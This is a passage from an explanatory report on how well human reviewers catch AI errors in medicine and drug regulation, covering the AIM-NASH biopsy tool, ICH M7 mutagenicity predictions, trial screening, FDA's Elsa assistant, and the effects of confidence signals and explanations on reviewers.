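The type of task also mattered. Pairs lost accuracy when choosing between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), but showed a gain of 0.19 when creating something, such as a text or an image, though that gain could be due to chance. A newer study, *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, fits this pattern. Health professionals rated the medical validity of texts about end-of-life care. An estimated 85% of ratings were high for AI drafts that physicians had revised,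 compared with 65% for texts by physicians alone and 53% for unrevised AI drafts. This supports keeping a person involved in writing, although high ratings don't show that the physicians removed every factual error.

The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback in any condition.

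When participants received explanations from the AI but no feedback, the human-AI pairs did clearly worse than the better partner working alone (*g* = −0.31). When participants received both, the estimate was +0.30, though the interval included zero. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain this result.

Results look better in healthcare, where *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, reports that most found benefits for human–AI teams. However, these studies usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies by Liu and colleagues found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

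### The argument against mandatory oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green uses evidence of this kind to argue that such policies have two flaws. First, people mostly cannot protect others from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility in the way policymakers hope. Second, the policies make flawed algorithms seem safe to adopt, and they reduce the accountability of the vendors and officials who choose them.

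In drug development, a sponsor might buy a biopsy model that consistently scores scarring too low and assign a pathologist to approve each score. Her presence helps persuade an ethics committee that the model is safe. If she misses the error, the people who bought and tested the model can point to her signature on every score. She takes the blame, although she had no say in the purchase and perhaps three minutes to review each slide.

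One reply is that accountability needs a named person, because patients and courts must be able to ask somebody why a decision was made, and a model cannot be held to account. But that person does not have to be the reviewer. Green's objection is strongest when the named person has the least control, and the executive who approved the model or the statistician who signed its test report may have had far more power than the reviewer to prevent the error.

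A better reply is that people have information that the model lacks. Agarwal's group found that radiologists' own estimates carried information beyond the model's predictions. An ideal combination of the two would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, while the model alone was more accurate than 78%. Similarly, an investigator may notice that a trial participant looks unwell when the model has only laboratory values. However, the radiologists failed to use their extra information to make better decisions when they saw the AI output. Developers may also be able to give future models the same clinical history that the radiologists had.

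Defenders of oversight can also argue that companies can test a reviewer as they would any other safeguard. They could plant known errors, count how many she catches and stop relying on her if she catches too few. This answers the complaint that oversight cannot work, but defenders who argue this way concede much of Green's case, since it means that nobody should rely on an untested reviewer. Green wants agencies to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require such evidence.

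Reviewers in many experiments catch some errors, and a safeguard that catches half of them can be worth having when the errors are serious. Green therefore overstates his case if he means that human review is useless. His argument about false assurance depends only on the weaker claim that reviewers catch fewer errors than the people relying on them believe, which the experiments on clinicians support well.

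### Dividing the cases

If people and models do worse together than apart, an organisation can divide the cases between them. The model decides the cases on which it is reliable, and people decide the rest without seeing its output. In the tiebreaker arrangement, by contrast, a person and the model both judge every case.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide cases between the model and radiologists for airspace opacity, an abnormally dense area in the lung. For each level of the model's prediction, they compared the average harm from errors if the model decided alone, a radiologist decided alone or a radiologist decided with AI. They counted a false alarm as half as bad as a missed abnormality, which matched the radiologists' own choices, and charged $10 for a radiologist's time.

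If a missed abnormality cost less than $100, the model would decide almost every case. As that cost rose, radiologists would decide more cases, up to 51%, mostly without AI. The most accurate division of cases would result in fewer harmful errors than having radiologists read everything, and would save $4.90 of radiologists' time per case.

These figures come from a calculation, not a test of the divided system. Radiologists who know they receive only the difficult cases may read them differently. The result also depends on the mistakes radiologists now make in combining the evidence. If they combined it correctly, far more cases would go to a radiologist with AI. Agarwal and colleagues add that the result may not hold for generative AI. Direct experiments are scarce. Only three in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues divided the work in advance, and their average gain (*g* = 0.22)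 over the human or AI alone, whichever was better, could easily be due to chance.

*Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a version for clinics proposed by Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers on the radiology experiment. The AI would read the cases on which it is confident, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing its output only when they are unsure. Showing them that output needs testing, because the cases left to clinicians are by definition those on which the AI is uncertain, and uncertain predictions were the ones that harmed radiologists' performance.

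The best clinical evidence comes from breast cancer screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to double reading or to a system in which AI scored each mammogram's risk. Mammograms with the highest scores went to two radiologists and the rest went to one. Lång and colleagues published the first results, covering about 80,000 women, in 2023. Screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under double reading, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. In results published in 2026, cancers that appeared between screening rounds, many of which screening had missed, were no more common with AI.

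This is much stronger evidence than a reader study because it comes from a large randomised trial in routine screening. But a radiologist still read every mammogram and could see the AI output. The trial therefore supports removing the second reader from low-risk cases, but doesn't show what would happen if the first reader were removed too.

A company that wants to go further needs a model whose confidence reliably predicts its errors. Suppose a tool is highly confident about 700 of 1,000 side-effect reports and labels 99% of those 700 correctly. On the other 300 it is only 70% accurate, while a scientist working alone is 88% accurate. If the tool labels the 700 and the scientist labels the 300, 957 labels are correct, compared with 903 if the tool labels them all.

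However, the scientist never sees 7 wrong labels among the confident ones. The company has to keep checking a random sample of those labels, because a new kind of report could raise that number without lowering the tool's confidence. It also has to confirm that people are better than the tool on the uncertain reports.

### Which reviews could go in medicines regulation

Regulators do not publish a list of reviews that companies may drop. The rules and cases described so far suggest these answers:

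| Use of AI | Could case-by-case review end? | What would have to remain |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking compounds in early research | Yes | Laboratory tests, including of some compounds that the model rejected |
| Checking the fill level of vials | Yes, with a fixed and well-tested model | Independent samples, and human approval of each batch |
| Sorting side-effect reports | In part | People reading the reports labelled "non-serious", or a large random sample of them |
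| Scoring biopsies with AIM-NASH | Not under the use that FDA has qualified | A pathologist who accepts or rejects the scores |
| Sending trial participants home | Very hard to justify | A physician responsible for the decision |
| Writing manufacturing procedures | No | Approval by the quality unit |
| Approving a medicine | No | A decision by the responsible authority |

The filling line is the easiest case because each decision is narrow and the manufacturer can check it by weighing the vial. The draft Annex 22 would allow such a model in critical work. Human responsibility then moves to the test criteria, the samples and the batch. In the EU, a designated Qualified Person must still certify each batch before release.

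In the earlier example of side-effect reports, overriding even a few correct "serious" labels did more harm than good. A company could therefore send every report labelled "serious" straight to the urgent queue, where staff would probably notice many of the false alarms. The scientist would instead review the "non-serious" labels, where a mistake does more harm.

Sending participants home is different because a single error could kill someone. In FDA's hypothetical Drug A example, a model makes this decision alone, but FDA uses the example to illustrate high risk and does not endorse the arrangement. Good clinical practice makes a qualified physician responsible for medical decisions in a trial. EU data protection law also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, with exceptions such as explicit consent. A trial may also contain only 20 reactions from which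 to judge the model's reliability, far too few to justify removing the physician.

US law requires a manufacturer's quality unit to approve documents. Even if the law allowed it, dividing the cases between software and reviewers would not work well, because a procedure has no single confidence score and its most dangerous error may be a missing step. A firm could still let software check formatting or cross-references without human review, which would give the quality officer more time for the parts that require knowledge of the process.

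## Evidence from drug trials, toxicology, safety monitoring and regulatory agencies

Researchers have collected far less data on people who review AI output in drug development than on clinicians. The best-documented case is AIM-NASH, a liver biopsy tool, because its developer had to show regulators how it performed with and without a pathologist. For other tasks, the evidence ranges from a randomised trial to press interviews.

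| Task | Reviewer | AI output | How often reviewers override it | Did the review improve the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring liver biopsies | One pathologist | Four scores per biopsy | Less than 2% of cases for each score | Barely, on the measure used |
| Predicting whether an impurity damages DNA | Toxicologist | Predictions from two models | Unclear | Probably, for negative predictions |
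| Finding patients for a trial | Trial staff | Eligibility, criterion by criterion | Unclear | Unclear, though staff with AI found more eligible patients |
| Sorting side-effect reports | Safety scientist | A label or priority | Unclear | Unclear |
| Summarising documents at an agency | Assessor | Text | Unclear | Unclear |

### A pathologist with a limited veto

In trials for the fatty liver disease MASH, biopsy scores help decide who can enter and whether the drug has worked. Pathologists often disagree about them. In one study by PathAI, the Boston company behind AIM-NASH, two pathologists reading the same biopsy agreed on the stage of scarring 61.5% of the time, and on the grade of inflammation only 45.3% of the time. Trials can reduce this variation by having two pathologists read each biopsy and a third settle disagreements. In February 2025, EMA's committee for human medicines agreed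 that a single pathologist could do the job with AIM-NASH, as EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) explains. (The tool also goes by AIM-MASH, since the disease changed its name.)

The tool grades fat and inflammation from 0 to 3, ballooning (the swelling of damaged liver cells) from 0 to 2, and scarring from 0 to 4. The pathologist first checks that the sample is good enough to score and looks for signs of other disease. She then considers each of the four scores. If her own reading is within one point of the tool's, she accepts the tool's score and signs off the case. If they differ by two points, she rejects the tool's score and a second pathologist reviews the slide. If the two pathologists can't agree, the first one's score is final.

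Under this rule, a pathologist who thinks the tool is wrong by one stage still accepts its score. EMA says the rule is meant to reduce individual bias and inconsistency, the same problem the tool is meant to solve. But one stage can decide a trial's outcome, as in the phase 3 trial of resmetirom, a drug for MASH, where one of the two main endpoints was an improvement in scarring of at least one stage without worsening disease activity.

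PathAI tested the complete procedure on 1,501 biopsies from three finished drug trials. Six expert liver pathologists read them with the tool, and eight pathologists read them without it, with at least three unaided readings per biopsy. Panels of experts supplied the reference scores. PathAI then measured how closely each set of readings matched the reference, using a weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (average observed difference in grades) / (average difference expected by chance).

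A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If readings differ from the reference by 0.35 stages on average, and chance would produce a difference of 1 stage, kappa is 0.65. PathAI had to show that kappa for assisted readings was at most 0.1 lower than for unaided ones.

It also calculated the results for the tool alone, which makes it possible to see what the pathologists contributed:

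| Feature | Pathologists alone | AIM-NASH alone | Pathologists with AIM-NASH | Change when a pathologist reviews the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.674 | 0.675 | 0.677 | +0.002 |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.416 | 0.419 | +0.003 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.562 | 0.563 | +0.001 |
| Scarring | 0.645 | 0.636 | 0.653 | +0.017 |

The tool clearly improved the pathologists' readings of inflammation and ballooning, the two features on which they disagree most, but the pathologists hardly improved the tool's scores. Even the gain they made for scarring is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure. Some of it may have come from leaving out difficult slides, since the assisted analysis covered 23 fewer biopsies than the tool-only analysis.

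The pathologists had little opportunity to do more. Two-stage disagreements occurred in 0.27% of cases for fat and 1.83% for scarring, or about 4 and 26 biopsies. One-stage disagreements were much more common, at 15% to 22% of cases depending on the feature, so the pathologists were not just accepting the tool's output. The procedure discarded most of their differing opinions.

Whether the two-point rule was wise depends on the feature being scored. Unaided pathologists' ballooning scores were much further from the reference than the tool's, so letting pathologists change the tool's ballooning scores freely would probably have made them less accurate. On scarring, unaided pathologists were about as good as the tool, and some of their one-stage objections may well have been right. PathAI could find out how much useful information the rule discards by comparing those objections with the reference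 scores.

The study also can't show how often pathologists relied too much on the tool, because PathAI did not deliberately insert wrong scores and EMA does not report separate results for biopsies that the tool scored wrongly. For most biopsies, different people made the assisted and unaided readings. Between 86 and 216 slides per feature were read by the same pathologist both with and without the tool. On these slides, the tool again made almost no difference for fat and scarring but a clear difference for inflammation.

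### Agreement that comes from a shared score

Pathologists using AIM-NASH agreed with each other almost perfectly. On a set of 79 slides, kappa between pairs of pathologists for inflammation was 1 with the tool and ranged from −0.05 to 0.47 without it. This consistency is an advantage in a trial, because random differences between pathologists can hide a drug's effect.

The pathologists' agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy, because pathologists who all start from the same score and can reject it only when it is two points off will nearly always agree. Their assisted readings of inflammation matched the expert panel's reference with a kappa of only 0.42, so they often agreed on a score that differed from the panel's.

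The tool's scores also vary between scans of the same slide. It gave the same scarring stage in 92.6% of comparisons when a laboratory scanned the slides on three different days, and in 86.8% when three sites scanned them. A pathologist in a trial normally sees one scan and one score, so she cannot know whether a second scan would have produced a different stage. If the two stages differed by only one, she would accept either under the two-point rule.

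Assisted readings may be biased towards stage 2 or 3 scarring. Compared with unaided readings, they were better at identifying patients at these stages (by 9.3 percentage points) but worse at ruling these stages out (by 8.6 points). Trials often recruit patients at these stages, so a sponsor could enrol more people whose disease is milder or more advanced than intended. The assisted readings were also not reliably within the 0.1 margin for separating stages 0 and 1 from the rest. EMA considered it debatable whether the difficulty with particular stages was systematic or due to chance, and the biopsies included few patients with early disease.

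The reference scores have limits because they also come from pathologists. *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials*, the tool's development paper, reports a more independent test, in which the tool's continuous scores predicted how long patients with stage 3 or 4 scarring went without their disease progressing. This supports the algorithm, but it doesn't show that a pathologist's review improves it.

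The same applies to PathAI's reanalyses of finished drug trials. In a phase 2 trial of resmetirom, the original pathologist found a marked improvement in disease activity in 56% of treated patients and 26% of those on placebo. With the tool's scores, the figures were 41% and 19%. The difference between the groups was statistically significant with both sets of scores. In a trial of another drug, pegbelfermin, the difference was significant only with the tool's scores. No pathologist reviewed the tool's scores in these reanalyses.

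### What EMA and FDA expect of the pathologist

EMA's qualification of AIM-NASH covers its use in enrolling patients and evaluating outcomes in phase 2 and 3 trials. It requires a qualified liver pathologist to take "an active role" by accepting or rejecting each score. It applies only to one model of slide scanner and the current, locked version of the software. Any company that uses the tool must document later changes to it, however minor, when applying for approval of its drug, and major changes may require a new qualification.

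EMA saw the risk that trials would rely mainly on the tool. It advises sponsors to check whether a drug's effect changes when the tool's scores replace the human scores for rejected slides. But rejected slides are so rare that this substitution will seldom change the result. Repeating the analysis for one-stage disagreements would be more informative, if pathologists record their own scores.

EMA and PathAI several times cited the pathologist's involvement as a reason to accept a weakness in the tool. During development, PathAI had not covered unfamiliar artefacts or tissue from other organs, and EMA thought this mattered less because a qualified pathologist would always be involved. The coloured overlays, which show the pathologist where the tool detected each feature, narrowly missed their target for ballooning. The lower confidence limit for correct highlighting had to exceed 85% but was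 83.3%. EMA accepted this partly because a person would also read the slide. When EMA worried that small software updates might add up, PathAI replied that the pathologist would help evaluate them.

The first argument is reasonable. A pathologist will probably notice a torn sample or the wrong kind of tissue, and comparisons of kappa barely reflect this. The third argument is weak because if an update shifted many scores by one stage, the pathologists would accept nearly all of them. PathAI plans to track both one-point and two-point disagreements and investigate significant shifts, which offers better protection.

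FDA qualified the tool nine months after EMA's committee did, and described assisted readings as "similar" to those of individual pathologists when compared with expert consensus. PathAI claimed superiority for ballooning, inflammation and several trial criteria in an announcement reported by CLP Magazine. Pulaski, Harrison, Mehta and colleagues reach the same conclusions in *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool* (2024). Both descriptions are fair, but for different features, because the tool made pathologists better at scoring inflammation and ballooning but left their scoring of fat and scarring about the same.

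FDA gives the pathologist full responsibility, which is hard to reconcile with a procedure that requires her to accept a score she believes is one stage wrong. FDA's announcement does not mention the two-point rule.

### Predicting whether an impurity damages DNA

Toxicologists have reviewed computer predictions for longer than most other professionals in this field. Chemical drugs contain traces of impurities left over from manufacturing or formed as the drug degrades. A few of these are mutagenic, meaning they can damage DNA and perhaps cause cancer, so much stricter limits apply to them. *Management of pharmaceutical ICH M7 (Q)SAR predictions* explains that the usual limit for long-term use is 1.5 micrograms a day, which corresponds to a theoretical extra cancer risk of 1 in 100,000.

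The standard laboratory check is the Ames test, which exposes bacteria to a substance and looks for mutations. Impurities are often too scarce or unstable to isolate for testing. Under ICH M7, an international guideline from 2014, a company may therefore predict the Ames result from the impurity's chemical structure. It must use two kinds of software:

- A rule-based model looks for structural alerts, which are chemical groups that scientists have linked to mutations. These models are called "expert" systems because people wrote the rules, although no person reviews the individual case.
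- A statistical model learns from large collections of past Ames results.

If neither model finds an alert, the company can treat the impurity as non-mutagenic without further testing, according to *An assessment of mutagenicity of chemical substances by (quantitative) structure–activity relationship*. If the models' predictions conflict, or if one model can't make a prediction because the molecule is too different from those it covers, a toxicologist can review the evidence and draw a conclusion. The guideline also allows expert review of clear predictions, positive or negative.

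Like the investigator's check in the Drug A example, the second model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each model misses 20% of mutagenic impurities, 4% get past both when their errors are independent, and 20% when they miss the same molecules. The true figure is probably in between, because rule-based and statistical models draw on overlapping knowledge of which chemicals have failed the Ames test. The guideline also requires the least from the reviewer when both models predict a negative, so an impurity that both miss can pass without anyone examining it.

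In a review, a toxicologist might look for laboratory-tested compounds that are chemically similar to the impurity. If a model flags a group of atoms, and the drug itself contains that group in the same surroundings and has passed the Ames test, she has a good reason to override the alert. This laboratory evidence puts her in a stronger position than a radiologist looking at the same X-ray as the model. But if the statistical model was trained on the compounds she finds, she would be counting the same results twice, as the radiologists did.

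The best-known evidence for this kind of review comes from an industry survey that Dobo and colleagues published in 2012, before the guideline. They found that about 94% of negative computer predictions were correct, and that expert knowledge raised this to about 99%. Expert knowledge would therefore have cut wrong negatives from roughly 6 in 100 to 1 in 100, a much larger gain than the pathologists achieved with AIM-NASH.

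Those percentages depend partly on which impurities the companies assessed. Suppose a model misses 20% of mutagens and clears 90% of harmless impurities. If 10% of the impurities are mutagenic, 97.6% of the model's negative predictions are correct. If 30% are mutagenic, only 91.3% of the same model's negative predictions are correct. The percentages also leave out the harmless impurities that cautious experts flagged unnecessarily, so a reviewer who cleared almost nothing could still have a very high percentage of correct negative predictions.

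In an invented example, software clears 800 impurities as non-mutagenic, but 40 of them are mutagenic. A toxicologist overrides the prediction for 30 of those 40 and for 20 of the 760 harmless ones. Of the 750 that remain cleared, 98.7% are harmless, up from 95%. However, the company now has to test or control 20 harmless impurities more strictly. Most people would accept that trade-off, but to judge it the company needs to know both how many mutagenic impurities the toxicologist caught and how many harmless ones were overridden.

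More recent papers focus on the difficult cases. *Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results* uses companies' unpublished data to estimate how likely a mutagen is to pass as harmless under different combinations of results, including when a model gives no answer. *The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions* argues that expert review can make predictions accurate enough to compare favourably with the reproducibility of the Ames test. Studies that use the Ames test as the reference can't show much more than this, because laboratories repeating the test do not always get the same result. Neither finding shows how often experts accept a wrong prediction when both models agree.

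There is also no standard procedure for the review. The guideline does not prescribe one, and a 2016 workshop in Tokyo was held because scientists had not reached sufficient consensus on one, according to *Meeting report, ICH M7 relevant workshop*. Toxicologists have since proposed several frameworks. Companies can also choose from more than twenty software tools, according to *Guidelines for the assessment and control of mutagenic impurities in pharmaceuticals*, and any that meets general validation principles is acceptable. A company could in theory try several and submit the two predictions that found no alert. An agency assessor who saw only those two would have no reason to object unless she ran other software herself.

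### Finding patients for trials

Trial staff spend much of their time reading medical records to see who meets the entry criteria. RECTIFIER, a system based on a language model, checks doctors' notes against these criteria. Unlu and colleagues tested it for COPILOT-HF, a heart failure trial. Its accuracy on 13 criteria ranged from 97.9% to 100%, compared with 91.7% to 100% for the trial's staff, according to *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials*. The largest difference was in judging whether a patient had symptoms of heart failure, where the staff made errors about four times as often.

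Unlu's group then ran a randomised trial, published in 2025, with 4,476 patients who might qualify based on their records. For half of them, staff screened the records by hand. For the rest, RECTIFIER screened the records first and staff checked the patients it flagged as potentially eligible. Staff found 458 eligible patients with the software (20.4%) and 284 without it (12.7%). Of these patients, 35 of the 458 and 19 of the 284 joined the heart failure trial.

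Randomisation should have given both groups about the same share of truly eligible patients, so the difference probably reflects how many records staff reviewed in the time available. That is a substantial benefit for a trial that struggles to recruit. The counts can't be used to judge how well staff checked the software's output, because they don't include how often staff overrode it or how often they were right to do so. Both enrolment figures are also small, so the true gain could be much larger or smaller.

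As with pre-sorted side-effect reports, staff read only the cases that RECTIFIER passes on, so nobody notices when it wrongly excludes a patient. That patient misses the chance to take part, and the trial may leave out a particular kind of patient, such as people whose notes are short because they rarely see a doctor.

Errors on single criteria also add up across a patient, as they do across the claims in a drafted summary. At 99% accuracy per criterion, with independent errors, software gets all 13 right for only 88% of patients. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* reports that another system, TrialGPT, was 87.3% accurate per criterion and reduced screening time by 42.6% in a user study. By the same calculation, it would get all 13 criteria right for about 17% of patients. Some of the mistakes wouldn't change the final decision, but a reviewer who reads only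 the overall verdict would miss many that do. The review adds that nobody has yet shown whether such time savings carry over to routine work at trial sites.

*AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* compared three language models with manual assessments for 85 patients and 341 possible matches between a patient and a trial. The models found between 83.3% and 92.2% of the positive assessments (their sensitivity). Models and reviewers disagreed more often on longer criteria, which often combine several conditions and exceptions, so staff could reasonably check long criteria first. Because the reviewers' own judgement was the reference, some disagreements may have been human mistakes. The models were older, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the rates may no longer apply.

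### Sorting side-effect reports

Companies and agencies have more guidance than evidence on how people should review AI in safety monitoring. The main guidance is *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (CIOMS, 2025), published on December 4, 2025. It is the final report of an expert group at the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) that began meeting in 2022. In the minutes of its June 2025 meeting, CIOMS (2025) summarised the group's principles as including a risk-based approach, evidence that a system is valid and robust, transparency and "calibrated human oversight".

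The group recognizes forms of oversight other than human-in-the-loop review. RAPS quotes the group as saying that, with a human on the loop, the machine either decides by itself or returns a result that a person checks. A third form, human in command, usually means that people decide whether and when to use the system.

The term "human on the loop" can describe very different amounts of human work. One company might have a safety scientist confirm every "non-serious" label, while another might let the software file the reports and have a supervisor look at a few each week. An inspector would learn more by asking how many labels people read, which ones, and how many they changed.

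If software labels 10,000 reports non-serious in a month and a scientist rereads a random 300 without finding a mistake, as many as 1% of the labels could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. Up to 100 serious reports could therefore be in the slow queue. This estimate assumes that she recognises every wrong label in the sample, and she may miss some if she sees the software's answer first.

Figures from real safety departments would show whether that worry is justified, but they are scarce. To produce them, a company would need to record the software's label, the scientist's decision and a later judgement based on the full case. Most companies could collect the first two automatically. The third takes expert time, and RAPS reports that the CIOMS group expects companies to rely less on teams of safety professionals as AI takes over some of their tasks.

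### AI inside the agencies

FDA's account of the errors its AI assistant Elsa can make changed within weeks of the launch in June 2025. In *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*, Al-Faruque (2025) reported that staff said Elsa was accurate and helpful for some tasks but sometimes gave wrong answers. RAPS (2025) reported that officials told a conference later that month that they had taken critical steps to make sure Elsa did not hallucinate like other AI tools. Some staff had also complained that its training data ended in April 2024, which matters when an assessor asks about current rules.

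In July, CNN published FDA employees' reports that Elsa, the agency's generative AI tool, had invented studies. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* quotes one employee as saying, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, replied that he had not heard those specific concerns. According to Gizmodo, he conceded that Elsa could "potentially hallucinate", like other language models, and an FDA spokesman disputed how CNN had presented the agency's information.

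One employee described wasting a lot of extra time because of the "heightened vigilance" that Elsa required, Futurism reported. If that experience is typical, assessors can save time with Elsa only by checking its output less than this employee did, at least on tasks where its errors are hard to spot. Elsa also lacked access to many of the documents that assessors need to judge a product's safety and effectiveness, according to NBC Palm Springs (2025). It reportedly could not give the number of times a company had applied for approval.

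These limits probably kept many of Elsa's errors away from the most important decisions. Makary told CNN that most staff used Elsa for its "organization abilities", such as finding studies and summarising meetings, according to NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*. But Elsa can still leave out a real study when staff use it to search, and an assessor may never notice. Invented studies are easier to catch because an assessor can look them up.

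Elsa's effect is harder to judge because using it was voluntary. Staff who distrusted it could avoid it, and those who used it most may have had easier tasks or more confidence in AI. Comparing the work of users and non-users would not show whether the tool made assessors better or worse. FDA has since released newer versions, which may have fixed the faults described in complaints from the summer of 2025.

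In September 2024, EMA and the heads of Europe's national medicines agencies published principles for their staff's use of language models. Under the principles, staff should take care over what data they enter, think critically about the output and cross-check it, keep learning how to use the tools, and know whom to consult when something goes wrong. Agencies should define acceptable uses and provide training. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't include an error rate to help an assessor decide how much to cross-check.

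The employees who spoke to CNN described errors by Elsa that they or their colleagues had noticed. This is good evidence that Elsa made mistakes and that some staff were checking carefully. However, an invented study that an assessor believed would not have appeared in their accounts, so the accounts do not measure how often assessors accept wrong outputs. The European principles do not measure this either.

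## Measures that keep human review effective

European medicines agencies advise their staff to think critically about AI output and to cross-check it. That advice is easy to give, but it doesn't change the information reviewers are shown or how much they must review. Organisations can also change what reviewers see, when they see it and whether anyone checks their work. Researchers have tested several such measures, nearly always with clinicians.

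### Warnings and confidence signals

A confidence signal should work better than a general warning because it points to particular outputs. Qazi and colleagues tested the two together in a randomised trial, posted as a preprint in June 2026. The 72 physicians, already trained to use language models, diagnosed six written cases and could open a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

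The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets and a coloured signal beside each recommendation. The researchers chose the colour by having three language models from different companies rate their confidence in the recommendation, then averaging the ratings. In the trial's registration, Qazi and colleagues planned a red signal when the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange when it was higher, and green only at 100%. For example, if the usual accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85%, and the signal would be red.

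The group with the reminder and signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is promising because developers can add both to an existing screen, but the interval is wide and the trial cannot show which cue helped.

It is also unclear whether the physicians rejected more good advice, because the abstract by Qazi and colleagues gives one result for all six cases without separating correct recommendations from wrong ones. Green required complete confidence, so some correct advice probably carried an orange signal, which may have made physicians doubt it.

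This matters in everyday use, where most advice is correct. If the cues made no difference on the three correct cases, they raised scores on the other three by 15.2 points. If they lowered scores on the correct cases by *L* points, they must have raised the others by 15.2 + *L*. With a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, the average effect would then be

0.05 × (15.2 + *L*) − 0.95 × *L*,

which is negative once *L* exceeds about 0.8 points. Even a slight loss of trust in good advice could cancel the benefit. The cues may equally have helped on the correct cases too, in which case the gain on the wrong ones was below 15.2 points.

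The planted errors are another reason for caution, because a language model can often recognise a mistake that a researcher has written into a text but is less likely to recognise one it would make itself. GPT-5.1 was one of the three models rating ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, so the signals may have flagged planted errors better than they would flag ChatGPT's own.

A signal that misses too many errors can make review worse. Suppose the seriousness tool mislabels 50 of 1,000 side-effect reports, and a scientist working without signals catches 25 of them. If red signals appear on 35 of the wrong labels and 95 of the correct ones, she can review only those 130 reports and accept the rest. If she judges all 130 correctly, 15 errors get through. But if the signals appear on only 20 of the wrong labels and she reviews only the flagged reports, at least 30 errors get through, compared with 25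 when she had no signals. The extra model ratings are cheap, but the company has to measure how many of the tool's errors they flag, and repeat this for every new version.

### Explanations

An explanation should let a reviewer see when a model has reached its answer for a bad reason. Jabbour and colleagues tested this between April 2022 and January 2023 with hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician saw nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without.

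Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose 4.4 points above their baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions and explanations, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). It fell by 11.3 points with a systematically biased model, and explanations did not reverse the drop. Yet the explanations made the fault visible by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

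A clinician benefits from such a highlight only if she notices it, realises that the feature is irrelevant and works out the diagnosis herself. The explanation helps only with the first step. It may add little even when the model is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the regions that had influenced the model. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant.

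Written explanations from a language model appeared to help radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than radiologists without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than those who saw its standard output.

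When both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the standard output. These figures do not support the researchers' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. Part of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% otherwise. Radiologists with the reasoning also followed correct advice somewhat more often.

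Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for whether the advice was correct. The advantage disappeared when the researchers kept only cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were either right in every format or wrong in every format. GPT-4 made only four mistakes with step-by-step reasoning, so the comparison of wrong advice is imprecise.

Lists of five possible diagnoses did worst. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists still gave it in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Doctors make such lists to avoid settling on one answer too early. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete, which discourages people from thinking of a sixth. However, the number of cases GPT-4 got wrong varied by format, so some of the difference in results may reflect which cases those were.

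Explanations also take time to read. Step-by-step reasoning averaged 189 words per case, three times as many as the standard output. A drug company might do better to give reviewers a link to evidence they can check. For the patient who fainted and "stayed for observation", a reviewer could judge seriousness better from the admission and discharge times in the hospital's letter than from a paragraph on why the tool classified the case as "non-serious". None of these experiments tested such links.

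### Making reviewers think first

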